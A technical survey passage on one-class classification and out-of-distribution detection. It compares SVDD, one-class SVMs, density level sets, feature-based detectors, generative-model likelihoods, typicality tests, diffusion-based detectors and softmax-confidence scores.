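$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\ R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Phi(x_i)-a\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

The constant $C$ sets the penalty for leaving an example outside the ball. A high $C$ makes the ball large enough to enclose every example, however unusual, while a lower $C$ allows a smaller ball that leaves a few outside.

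The same steps as before give a centre $a = \sum_i\alpha_i\Phi(x_i)$, with weights between 0 and $C$ that add up to 1. The weights now maximise

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x_i) - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x_i,x_i)$ is always 1, so the first sum is 1 whatever the weights are. Only the second sum depends on the weights, and the one-class SVM minimises that same sum. If $C = 1/(\nu n)$, the two methods therefore find the same weights and accept the same inputs. Geometrically, the Gaussian kernel maps every input onto a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a plane can cut the same cap from that sphere as a ball can. The two methods also coincide for any other kernel with a constant $k(x,x)$.

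The two methods draw different boundaries when the developer uses the raw measurements without such a kernel. For Tax's apples and pears, plotted by width and weight, SVDD draws a circle around the fruit, so a fruit far from the others falls outside it. The one-class SVM draws a straight line between the fruit and the origin and accepts everything beyond it, including an apple far larger than any real one. Early target-recognition networks had trouble with the same kind of open boundary. Later methods replace the fixed kernel with features that a neural network learns, which creates other problems.

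### Level sets as a classification problem

Steinwart and colleagues get around the lack of abnormal examples by turning the reference measure into a second class. They label the training data $y = 1$, draw artificial inputs from $\mu$, and label those $y = -1$. If a share $s$ of the combined inputs is real, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y=1\mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x)+1-s}.$$

The best classifier labels $x$ as "real" when this probability is above one half, which happens when $h(x) > (1-s)/s$. So if $\rho = (1-s)/s$, the classifier's boundary is the boundary of the level set.

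If $\rho = 0.1$, then $s = 1/1.1$, or about 0.909. An input with $h(x) = 0.05$ has a probability of 0.0455 / (0.0455 + 0.0909), or about 0.33, and is an anomaly. An input with $h(x) = 0.2$ has a probability of about 0.67, and the detector accepts it. Tax used Bayes' rule in the same form but assumed outliers were spread evenly over the region, whereas here $\mu$ can be any distribution the developer can sample from.

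The error of a detector is now

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,Q(\text{rejected}) + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\mu(\text{accepted}),$$

and the developer can measure both parts, the first on normal examples held back from training and the second on fresh samples from $\mu$. Accepting everything is no longer the best rule. At $\rho = 0.1$ it has an error of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. A detector that rejects 5% of normal inputs and accepts 20% of the reference volume does better, with an error of (0.05 + 0.02)/1.1, or about 0.064.

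Steinwart and colleagues prove that the errors of a sequence of detectors approach the lowest possible value if and only if their accepted regions approach the true level set. This was useful because no one had known how to estimate from test data how far a detector was from the level set, so there was no good way to compare detectors on real problems.

Their shorter paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification*, also derives learning rates. These depend partly on how much of the reference volume has a density close to $\rho$:

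$$\mu(\{|h-\rho|\le t\}) \le C\,t^{q} \quad\text{for small } t$$

A large $q$ means that few inputs have a density close to $\rho$, so a small error in the estimated density puts few inputs on the wrong side. If the density is nearly flat around $\rho$, the same error can misplace a large region.

Practitioners were already training classifiers against artificial outliers as a heuristic. The equivalence justifies this only if the artificial outliers come from $\mu$ and their weight matches $\rho$. Steinwart and colleagues warn that generating them in other ways can give poor results.

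### Sixteen months of network traffic

They tested the idea on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer in ordinary use. Twelve features described each hour, including the number of sessions, the average number of bytes per session and the number of different addresses contacted. They used 4,000 of the 11,664 hourly records for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and the remaining 5,664 for testing. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and used the uniform distribution over the resulting 12-dimensional cube as the reference.

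The comparison covered four methods: the new one, a support vector machine trained to separate the traffic from uniform samples; the one-class SVM; a single bell curve in 12 dimensions; and a mixture of several such curves. Over levels from 0.005 to 50, the new method and the mixture nearly tied, and both had much lower errors than the other two at almost every level. On synthetic data drawn from a bell curve or a mixture of two, the matching density model did best and the new method usually came second.

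This result does not show that the one-class SVM is inferior, because the experiment graded it by its error against a reference measure, which the method does not use. Steinwart and colleagues admit that this may penalise it, but say they know of no fairer comparison. They would also have preferred a reference that captured some notion of anomalous behaviour, but the two density models could work only with a uniform one. The test also measured how tightly each method enclosed normal traffic, not how well it caught intrusions, some of which may resemble normal traffic.

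Uniform samples also become less useful as the number of features grows. If normal traffic filled half the range of each of the 12 features, the box around it would take up 1/4,096 of the cube, and only two or three of the 10,000 artificial training inputs would land inside. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the box would take up about $10^{-925}$ of the volume under the same assumption. Nearly every uniform sample would look like television static, which a classifier can tell from photographs without learning much about the boundary around the photographs. The 2006 paper *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* identifies this curse of dimensionality and offers better ways to generate the artificial data. In its benchmarks, training against artificial data was generally more reliable than the one-class approach.

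### The same data in other coordinates

What counts as a uniform reference depends on how the inputs are recorded, so the choice is less neutral than it looks. Suppose the intensity of light at a sensor, $x$, is uniform between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 throughout that range, so no value there is more anomalous than any other, and any density level below 1 accepts them all.

Now record $y = x^2$ instead. This loses no information, since anyone can recover $x$ by taking the square root. The probability that $y$ is below some value equals the probability that $x$ is below its square root, which is $\sqrt{y}$. Differentiating gives the density of $y$:

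$$p(y) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}} = \frac{1}{2x}$$

A level of 1 now accepts only inputs with $x$ below 0.5, so the half of the data with $x$ above 0.5 becomes anomalous.

Even if the share of accepted inputs is fixed, which inputs the detector rejects depends on how brightness is recorded. If the detector has to accept 95%, the smallest region in terms of $y$ rejects the brightest 5%. If the developer had recorded $z = \sqrt{x}$, the density would be $2z$, and the smallest region would reject the darkest 5%. In terms of $x$, every region with 95% of the data has the same volume. Image files usually store something closer to the square root of the light intensity than to the intensity, for reasons that have nothing to do with anomalies.

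The reference measure changes in each case. Squaring stretches the top of the scale and compresses the bottom, since a short interval of width $dx$ at $x$ has width $2x\,dx$ on the $y$ scale. Measuring volume in $y$ therefore amounts to using a reference for $x$ that gives bright values more volume than dark ones. If the developer had converted the original reference to the new scale along with the data, the detector would have accepted the same inputs as before. Multiplying every value by 255 doesn't change which inputs a minimum-volume set contains, because it enlarges all volumes by the same factor.

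Le Lan and Dinh prove much more general versions of this. Under weak assumptions, some invertible change of coordinates makes any distribution uniform, so a density threshold can no longer separate anomalies from normal inputs. Another can give each input almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged. Knowing the true density perfectly is therefore not enough to identify anomalies. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through an analytic case in which searching for low density fails after a change of variables.

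Le Lan and Dinh defend these constructions against the objection that they are contrived, since nobody picks coordinates to defeat a detector. They reply that cameras and image processing already transform the data in ways that nobody designed with anomalies in mind. They also built an example with ordinary pixel values, an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, with colour values spread over a cube of volume 1,000. About one in a thousand is white, but the white pixels all fall in a cube of volume 1, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. The only group with a lower density, 0.0001, is a particular dark grey that makes up one pixel in ten thousand. To a person, the white pixels are the obvious outliers. A density threshold can pick out the grey ones, but it cannot reject white without rejecting black.

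### The assumption about the unseen class

If the developer knew the distribution of outliers, the best detector for a given false-alarm rate would reject the inputs where $h_1(x)/h_0(x)$ is largest, with $h_1$ the density of outliers and $h_0$ the density of normal inputs. A level set rejects the inputs where $1/h_0(x)$ is largest. Scott and Blanchard (2009) conclude in *Novelty detection* that the level set is optimal if $h_1$ is constant, which Tax assumed. If outliers are far from uniform and overlap with the normal data, the level set can do arbitrarily badly.

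Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault makes it return values very close to the average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The minimum-volume set from −1.96 to 1.96 accepts practically all of the faulty readings. A detector that rejected the middle 5% of the curve instead would raise just as many false alarms and catch about 47% of the faulty readings, but it would miss faults that produce extreme readings. Which detector is better depends on which faults are expected.

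So a one-class rule makes an assumption about the class it never saw, even if implicitly. In the one-class SVM, the Gaussian kernel measures distance in whatever coordinates the developer supplies. As the kernel narrows, the SVM's boundary approaches a level set of the density in those coordinates, so the data format determines the reference measure. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* recommends SVDD and the one-class SVM because they learn a boundary "without strong distributional assumptions". This is true of how they treat normal data, which need not follow a bell curve or any other standard shape, but not of how they treat the unseen class.

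### Stating the reference openly

Defenders of the approach can accept all of this. For Steinwart and colleagues, $\mu$ and $\rho$ define what counts as an anomaly, and the user picks them to suit the application. Once they are fixed, every input has a correct answer, and there is no further assumption that could be false. Le Lan and Dinh similarly favour scoring inputs by the ratio of the data's density to that of an explicit background distribution, because the ratio stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates.

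Defining an anomaly as an input whose density falls below a chosen level removes much of the vagueness in "out of distribution". A developer with a thousand daylight photographs of pets cannot tell whether the source contains only daylight photographs or also one night photograph in a thousand. Suppose night photographs take up half of the reference volume, and any in the source are spread evenly over that half. Their density is then 0.002 if the source includes them and 0 if it does not. Both values are below a level of 0.01, so a photograph of a cat at night is an anomaly either way, and the developer does not need to know which source is the right one.

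Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this reply. Often the inputs already belong to two classes and only the labels are missing. An hour of network traffic, for example, either contains an intrusion or does not, whatever reference the analyst prefers. If the recorded traffic includes some intrusions, the ideal $\mu$ is the distribution of the intrusions and the ideal $\rho$ is twice their frequency, or 0.02 if they occur in 1% of hours. The analyst knows neither and has to guess. More unlabelled traffic does not correct a bad guess, and a detector can be nearly perfect when measured against its reference and still miss most attacks. For the same reason, Steinwart and colleagues object to the common practice of evaluating anomaly detectors on data sets with hidden classes, where the result depends heavily on how well the reference happened to fit.

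Detecting unfamiliar inputs to a classifier is usually a problem of this second kind. The developer wants the aeroplane rejected because the network will call it a cat, and its density relative to some reference matters only if it helps to do that. How much to trust a boundary around the inputs therefore depends on how well the choice of reference density is justified. Smyth modelled unknown faults with a flat density over a bounded range. He called the choice "basically ill-posed", but it worked with two well-understood sensor features. A flat density is much harder to justify for unfamiliar photographs described by 3,072 colour values, because images drawn from it would look like static, which cameras hardly ever record.

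## Boundaries around learned features and likelihoods from generative models

The one-class SVM and SVDD accept any numerical features as input, but they work poorly on raw pixel values. The Gaussian kernel treats two photographs as similar if their colours match pixel by pixel. Two photographs of the same cat from slightly different angles can match less well than photographs of a frog and a deer that are both standing on grass.

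In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) treated each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn as normal. They trained detectors on that class's 5,000 images and tested whether the detectors could distinguish it from the other nine. A one-class SVM on compressed pixel values had an AUROC of 0.50 for birds, no better than chance, and 0.56 for cats. It did best on trucks, at 0.76, and nearly as well on frogs. Most truck pictures divide horizontally into street and sky, and the frog pictures have similar colours overall, so the SVM may have learned the layout and colours of the pictures more than their subjects. Kernel methods also require a lot of computation on large data sets, because they compare every training example with every other.

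In response, some researchers kept the boundary but drew it around features from a neural network. Others returned to estimating the density of the inputs with much more powerful models.

### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Ruff and colleagues' method, Deep SVDD, keeps the enclosing ball of SVDD and replaces the fixed mapping $\Phi$ with a neural network $\phi$, whose weights $W$ it learns. In its simpler form the objective is

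$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2.$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the network's outputs and a centre $c$. The second discourages large weights. After training, the squared distance $\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$ is the anomaly score. Bringing every dog close to $c$ should force the network to keep what dogs have in common and discard how they differ. A truck lacks those common properties, so its output should be further from $c$. A second form of the objective also learns the radius of a ball around $c$ and keeps the parameter $\nu$, which again caps the share of training examples outside the ball.

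But the objective has no term for trucks, so the network can reach an even lower value by ignoring its input. If all its weights are zero, it gives the same output for every input. If $c$ equals that output, both terms are zero, the lowest value possible. Every input then has a score of zero, and the detector accepts them all. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. Minimising only false alarms leads to the same problem. Ordinary SVDD avoids collapse because its mapping is fixed, and a Gaussian kernel never maps two different inputs to the same point.

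Preventing the collapse requires several restrictions. Ruff and colleagues fix $c$ at the network's average output on some training data before minimising this objective, because if training could move $c$, it would probably end at the all-zero solution. In their experiments, the network starts with weights from an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct the images. They also remove the bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums. A layer with bias $b$ computes $\sigma(Wz+b)$ from the previous layer's output $z$. With $W=0$, this is $\sigma(b)$ for every input, and the later layers can turn that constant into $c$.

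Activation functions with an upper limit, such as the sigmoid, can reintroduce a bias. If some feature is positive for every input, a very large weight on it pushes the sigmoid close to 1 for all of them, and the next layer can use that output as a constant. Ruff and colleagues therefore use activation functions without such a limit.

These restrictions prevent the simplest ways of producing a constant output, but the network can still improve its objective by reducing any variation among normal inputs, including variation that would have exposed an anomaly. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) replaces the restrictions on biases and activations with one of two regularisers. One injects noise through an extra classification loss, and the other penalises the network when the variance within a training batch falls below a threshold. *A Unifying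 Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to regularise against collapse as a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse and the heuristic choice of centre and radius among the method's deficiencies.

On handwritten digits, Deep SVDD's AUROC averaged 0.95 over the ten classes, compared with 0.91 for the one-class SVM. On CIFAR-10 both methods averaged 0.65. Ruff and colleagues gave the SVM some advantage by using a tenth of the test images to choose its kernel width. Even so, learning features from one class alone had not solved the problem for photographs. Deep SVDD's AUROC was 0.51 for birds, and the SVM was better for deer, frogs and trucks.

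### One-class models on a classifier's features

A classifier trained on several classes can't map every input to the same point in feature space, because it has to separate the classes. The developer can leave that network unchanged and fit a one-class model to its features.

The best-known example uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to this task in 2018. Let $e(x)$ be the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of training class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around those averages and with each other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the score as

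$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the average by 2 on only the first feature has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2=1$, while the same difference on only the second gives $(2/0.5)^2=16$. The accepted region is a set of ellipsoids, one around each class average, and using this score amounts to modelling each class as a multivariate bell curve.

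Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, object that features are not guaranteed to follow a bell curve. They also point out that Lee and colleagues' stronger version, which combines distances from all layers, trains a separate model on samples from each OOD data set.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine information from different layers without using OOD samples. They group the features at each layer into clusters, model each cluster as a Gaussian, and estimate how often training inputs pass from one cluster to another in the next layer. An input scores low if its features are unusual at some layer or if it takes an unusual path between clusters. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 images spread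 over many paths, while photographs of house numbers were concentrated on a few. The Mahalanobis method is a special case of this model. Their method had the best AUROC in 33 of 35 comparisons, excluding a method that retrains the classifier.

Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of the clusters. Sun and colleagues (2022) scale every feature vector to length 1 and score an input by its distance to the $k$-th closest training example. The accepted region can follow the shape of the training data, but the detector has to store those examples and search them for every new input. The distance also weights all directions in feature space equally, even if some don't help to identify unfamiliar inputs.

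Outside-the-Box, by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, uses a simpler shape. For each class, it clusters the features of correctly classified training examples and encloses each cluster in a box that spans the smallest to the largest value of every feature. When the network labels a new input "cat", the detector accepts it only if its features lie inside one of the boxes for cats. This check is fast and shows which feature caused a rejection. But boxes ignore relationships between features. If two features both range from 0 to 10 and are always nearly equal in training, an input with values 0 and 10 is inside the box, though its Mahalanobis distance would be large.

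Most of these detectors use the last hidden layer. Abdelzad and colleagues argue that this layer is the wrong choice because training shapes it to separate the known classes from each other. In a two-dimensional plot of one network's last-layer features, the ten CIFAR-10 classes form ten separate clusters, and a detector must distinguish the unfamiliar images from all of them. At an earlier layer, the CIFAR-10 images form a single group, with most of the unfamiliar images outside it.

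Their detector reduces the output of an early layer to a short list of numbers, the average absolute value of each channel, and fits a one-class SVM to these lists. With one CIFAR-10 network and pictures of scenes as the unfamiliar inputs, its FPR95 was 2.5%, compared with 27.8% for the largest output probability and 63.5% for the Mahalanobis distance near the output.

The SVM learns only from normal data, but Abdelzad and colleagues choose its layer by testing every layer on an OOD data set and keeping the one with the fewest errors. They report that four different OOD sets all led to the same layer of a CIFAR-10 network, so the choice seems to depend less on which set is used. The chosen layer changed when they trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. All four OOD sets came from other image collections, and early layers respond mostly to edges,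 colours and textures, so the detector may partly be recognising how a collection was processed. It might then reject a blurred photo of a cat, which is a CIFAR-10 class, and accept an unfamiliar animal photographed in the usual way.

Whichever layer they use, these detectors can reject an aeroplane only if the classifier's features differ for it.

### Generative models and the house numbers

A generative model learns to produce new examples like those in its training data. Many such models also return a density $p(x)$ for any image, so they give the level sets of the inputs directly, without a classifier. The idea of using a density model to screen a classifier's inputs dates from the early 1990s, but it became practical for photographs only with deep networks.

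One family, called normalising flows, computes the density exactly. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of equally many numbers $z=f(x)$, which should follow a standard bell curve. The density of the image is then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses volume near $x$. Training adjusts the network to make the training images as likely as possible.

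Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it assigned to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. They repeated the test with a model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and tested on handwritten digits from MNIST. Their measure, bits per dimension, is lower when the density is higher.

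| Training data | Own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models assigned higher densities to the out-of-distribution images than to test images from their own dataset. For the CIFAR-10 model, the difference is 1.075 bits per colour value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image, so a typical house-number image has about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that rejects low-density images would reject typical CIFAR-10 photographs before house numbers.

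Models trained on celebrity portraits or on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher density than the kind of images they were trained on, and so did two other kinds of generative model. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers. Choi, Jang and Alemi reported similar failures at about the same time.

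Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house numbers still received higher likelihoods from flows whose volume term in the formula above is the same for every image. They trained these flows because the volume term had seemed to be the cause. In the earlier flows, it was much higher for the house numbers, while $\log p_z(f(x))$ was slightly lower, as one would hope.

### Why a correct density can rank foreign data higher

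Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the result needs no special explanation from deep learning. Their example resembles the sensor fault that kept readings too close to the average. A model has perfectly learned the density of $N(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data have the same mean but a small standard deviation $\varepsilon$. For data $X$ from either source, the average log density under the model is

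$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]=-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[X^2].$$

The average of $X^2$ is 1 for the training source and $\varepsilon^2$ for the foreign one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the average log-density under the model is −1.42 for the training data and −0.92 for the foreign data, which scores higher because its values lie near the peak of the density. A detector that scores single values by their density would have an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing, even though its model of the training data is perfect.

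Nalisnick and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the images. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. This also fits the asymmetry, because the wider CIFAR-10 distribution does not sit inside the narrower one.

Zhang and Wischik consider low density a reasonable criterion for detecting outliers, but they recommend the likelihood ratio for deciding whether an input came from another distribution. They treat using the density alone as the special case in which unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly.

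Their example shows that even a perfect model can fail, but real models also make errors. Li and colleagues note that flows tend to learn correlations between neighbouring pixels more than the content of the picture. Neighbouring pixels are very predictable in a smooth image of a house number, so a flow may give it a high likelihood. Both explanations may be right, but a better model would fix only the errors that come from imperfect learning.

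### Typicality

Samples may rarely come from the region where the density is highest, because that region may have very little volume. For example, if we draw 3,072 independent numbers from $N(0,1)$, one for each colour value of a small photograph, the density is highest at the origin, where all of them are 0. But nearly every sample lies at a distance between 53 and 58 from the origin, close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4. The samples form a thin shell, and practically none fall near the centre.

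Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose density is unusual in either direction. The average of $-\log p(x)$ over the model's own samples is its entropy, $\mathbb{H}[p]$. A batch of $M$ inputs is typical if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\mathbb{H}[p]\right|\le\epsilon.$$

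In practice they estimate the entropy from the training images. To choose $\epsilon$, they repeatedly draw batches from normal images held back from training and measure how much the average varies. The test works well on the narrow bell curve when there are many dimensions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the foreign samples lie about 5.5 from the origin instead of 55.4, and the test rejects them because they are too likely.

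For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged all batches of ten house numbers and only 1% of batches of ten CIFAR-10 images. With batches of two, it flagged 42% of the house-number batches. This weakness on small batches seriously limits the test's use for screening a classifier's inputs, which often arrive one at a time and from mixed sources.

Larger batches help only if the average density differs. Even with batches of 150 images, the test flagged only about 20% of those from CIFAR-100. With a model trained on celebrity portraits, the densities of the portraits and of CIFAR images overlapped so much that no threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the portraits. The densities overlapped less with other kinds of generative model, so the overlap came partly from the model. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that the distribution of likelihoods has a fundamental limitation,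 seemingly worse than their earlier results suggested.

Li and colleagues also question the definition. The shell appears when one measures distance from the origin, but one could instead measure the average of the 3,072 numbers. The origin is then typical, since samples have averages close to 0. A point where every number is 1 is 55.4 from the origin, so it lies in the shell, but a sample is unlikely to have an average near 1. The formal definition specifies $\log p(x)$ as the quantity to measure, but that brings back the density's dependence on how the data were recorded.

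### Better models of normal data, worse detectors

Detection can improve even as a model fits the normal data worse, which suggests that poor models are not the main problem. Li and colleagues showed this with the features of a network trained on ImageNet-1K. They started with the model behind the Mahalanobis score, which uses a Gaussian for each class and a covariance estimated from the data. Then they gradually replaced that covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. The fit to held-out ImageNet features got steadily worse, while the AUROC for detecting images of new classes steadily rose.

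They give a one-dimensional example of how this can happen. Normal data follow $N(0,1)$, unfamiliar data follow $N(2,1)$, and the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The correct mean, 0, gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because the detector also rejects very negative values, where unfamiliar data hardly ever occur. Moving the mean towards minus infinity makes the model fit the normal data very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the detector then rejects only the largest values.

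The absurd model would have had an AUROC of 0.08 if the unfamiliar data had been centred on −2, so this example does not show how to build detectors. Similarly, the ImageNet experiment does not show that a crude covariance is generally better, but it does show that developers cannot choose between detectors by how well they fit normal data. This is awkward because that fit is one of the few things developers can measure using only normal data.

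Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, which learns to estimate the clean image or the added noise from a noisy image. Its loss measures its errors and is closely related to the likelihood, so a high loss might indicate an unfamiliar image. With a large model trained on ImageNet-1K, this score did reasonably well on plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model often restored noisy Textures images accurately, though it hadn't trained on them. About a quarter of the Textures images show an ImageNet class, but this overlap alone would still allow a perfect detector to reach an AUROC of about 0.87.

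### Adding a second signal to diffusion models

Newer detectors still use diffusion models but no longer rely on the loss alone. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, first work out when reconstruction error ranks inputs the wrong way round. Let $p$ be the normal source and $q$ the foreign one. The noisy image is $X_t=\alpha_t X+\beta_t\cdot\text{noise}$, where $X$ is the clean image and the two coefficients set the amount of noise. For the best possible denoiser of normal images, the average error on foreign images minus the average error on normal ones is

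$$\Delta=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}_q(X\mid X_t)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}_p(X\mid X_t)]\Big)+\frac{\beta_t^4}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\|^2.$$

The bracket compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has a denoiser made for it. The last term is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser on foreign images, and it is never negative. If the foreign images are much simpler, the bracket is negative and can outweigh the extra error. When it does, the foreign images have the lower reconstruction error.

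In a simplified version of Javid and colleagues' example, normal values are either −1 or 1, and foreign values are all 0. Heavy noise hides whether a normal input was −1 or 1, so the denoiser's best estimate is close to 0. Its squared error is then about 1 for normal values and about 0 for foreign ones.

But the denoiser is more sensitive to small changes in the noisy input around 0, where they move its best guess towards −1 or 1, than around 1. DUO therefore combines the reconstruction error with a measure of this sensitivity. It shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, records how the features in an intermediate layer change, and adds up the three largest components of that variation. It then rescales both signals using normal images and takes their weighted average.

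Javid and colleagues tested DUO on 12 pairs of image datasets from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of house numbers and a set of celebrity portraits, using each in turn as the normal data. They compared it with older methods and three other detectors from 2026. Of these three, EigenScore measures the remaining uncertainty about the clean image, GEPC checks whether the model behaves consistently when the image is transformed, and SCOPED uses the curvature of the learned density.

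| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood from a diffusion model | 0.584 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 |
| GEPC | 0.784 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.897 |

DUO reached 0.986 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the pair on which the earlier likelihoods had clearly failed. With a model trained on small ImageNet images and tested on house numbers and Textures, it averaged 0.882, compared with 0.732 for EigenScore. It takes 0.28 seconds per image, while EigenScore takes 9.48. These results answer much of the practical objection to diffusion models. They also support Li and colleagues' diagnosis, since the improvement came from measuring something other than how well the model reconstructs an input.

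DUO uses no real OOD images. To choose the intermediate layer, it rotates and flips normal images and looks for the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. This assumes that the chosen layer will also work for other unfamiliar images, which normal data can't confirm.

DUO's results varied widely between pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUROC was 0.657 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.544 for celebrity portraits. DiffPath, an older detector that follows the path an image takes through the diffusion process, scored 0.887 on those portraits. But with house numbers as the normal data, DiffPath scored 0.328 on the same portraits and DUO scored 0.996.

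## Treating a confident output as the expected one

A detector that uses only the classifier's output takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier produces that output anyway, and the developer doesn't have to retrain the network. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of every training example, and a diffusion model needs its own training run. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) timed common detectors on ImageNet-1K, and several that model the features took far longer than output-based ones, either to set up or to score each image.

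The output is also small, with 10 numbers for CIFAR-10 compared with 3,072 for the photograph. It reflects the task too. Strange wallpaper behind a cat makes the photograph unusual, but a good classifier ignores it and returns an ordinary output. Using the output also avoids the problem with coordinates. If a camera starts storing the square root of brightness and the developer reverses this before the image reaches the network, the output stays the same. The score doesn't use a density over images, so nobody has to choose a reference measure for them.

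The simplest output scores are based on the assumption that a normal input produces a confident output. Each gives an unusual one-class rule, because the shape of the accepted region is fixed in advance and normal examples set only the threshold. In a one-class SVM, normal examples also determine the shape.

### The largest probability

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether it could detect the network's mistakes and inputs from another source on image, text and speech tasks. Some of their results for inputs from another source are below.

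| Known inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average top probability on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other subjects | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Words in newspaper text | Words in weblogs | 0.61 | 0.93 |

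A top probability of 0.91 for random noise makes no sense as the chance that the noise shows a particular digit, but it still works fairly well as a score because real digits usually score higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the probability is misleading in isolation, but that comparing it between inputs is often sufficient to detect out-of-distribution ones. The score did badly at detecting weblogs, whose style is close to that of newspapers.

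### The accepted region on a triangle

With three classes, say cat, dog and horse, every possible output is a point on a triangle. The corners are the certain outputs, such as (1, 0, 0) for "cat", and the centre is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The outputs that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.9 form a small triangle at the cat corner, with sides a tenth as long as those of the whole. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts three of these small triangles, one at each corner, which together make up 3% of the area. As the threshold falls, they grow, and at 0.5 they meet at the midpoints of the sides. The detector then rejects only an upside-down triangle in the middle, which is a quarter of the area.

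Entropy is another common measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero at the corners and highest at the centre, so a detector accepts inputs whose outputs have low entropy. The accepted regions again surround the corners, but their boundaries are curved and reach further along the sides than towards the centre. With a threshold of $\log 2$, about 0.69, the detector accepts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rejects (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), whose entropy is 0.74. The largest probability ranks these two outputs the other way round. The two scores can disagree on ranking only when there are more than two classes, and in practice the difference seems small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the output from a uniform distribution, which ranks outputs exactly as entropy does, and got results close to those of the largest probability.

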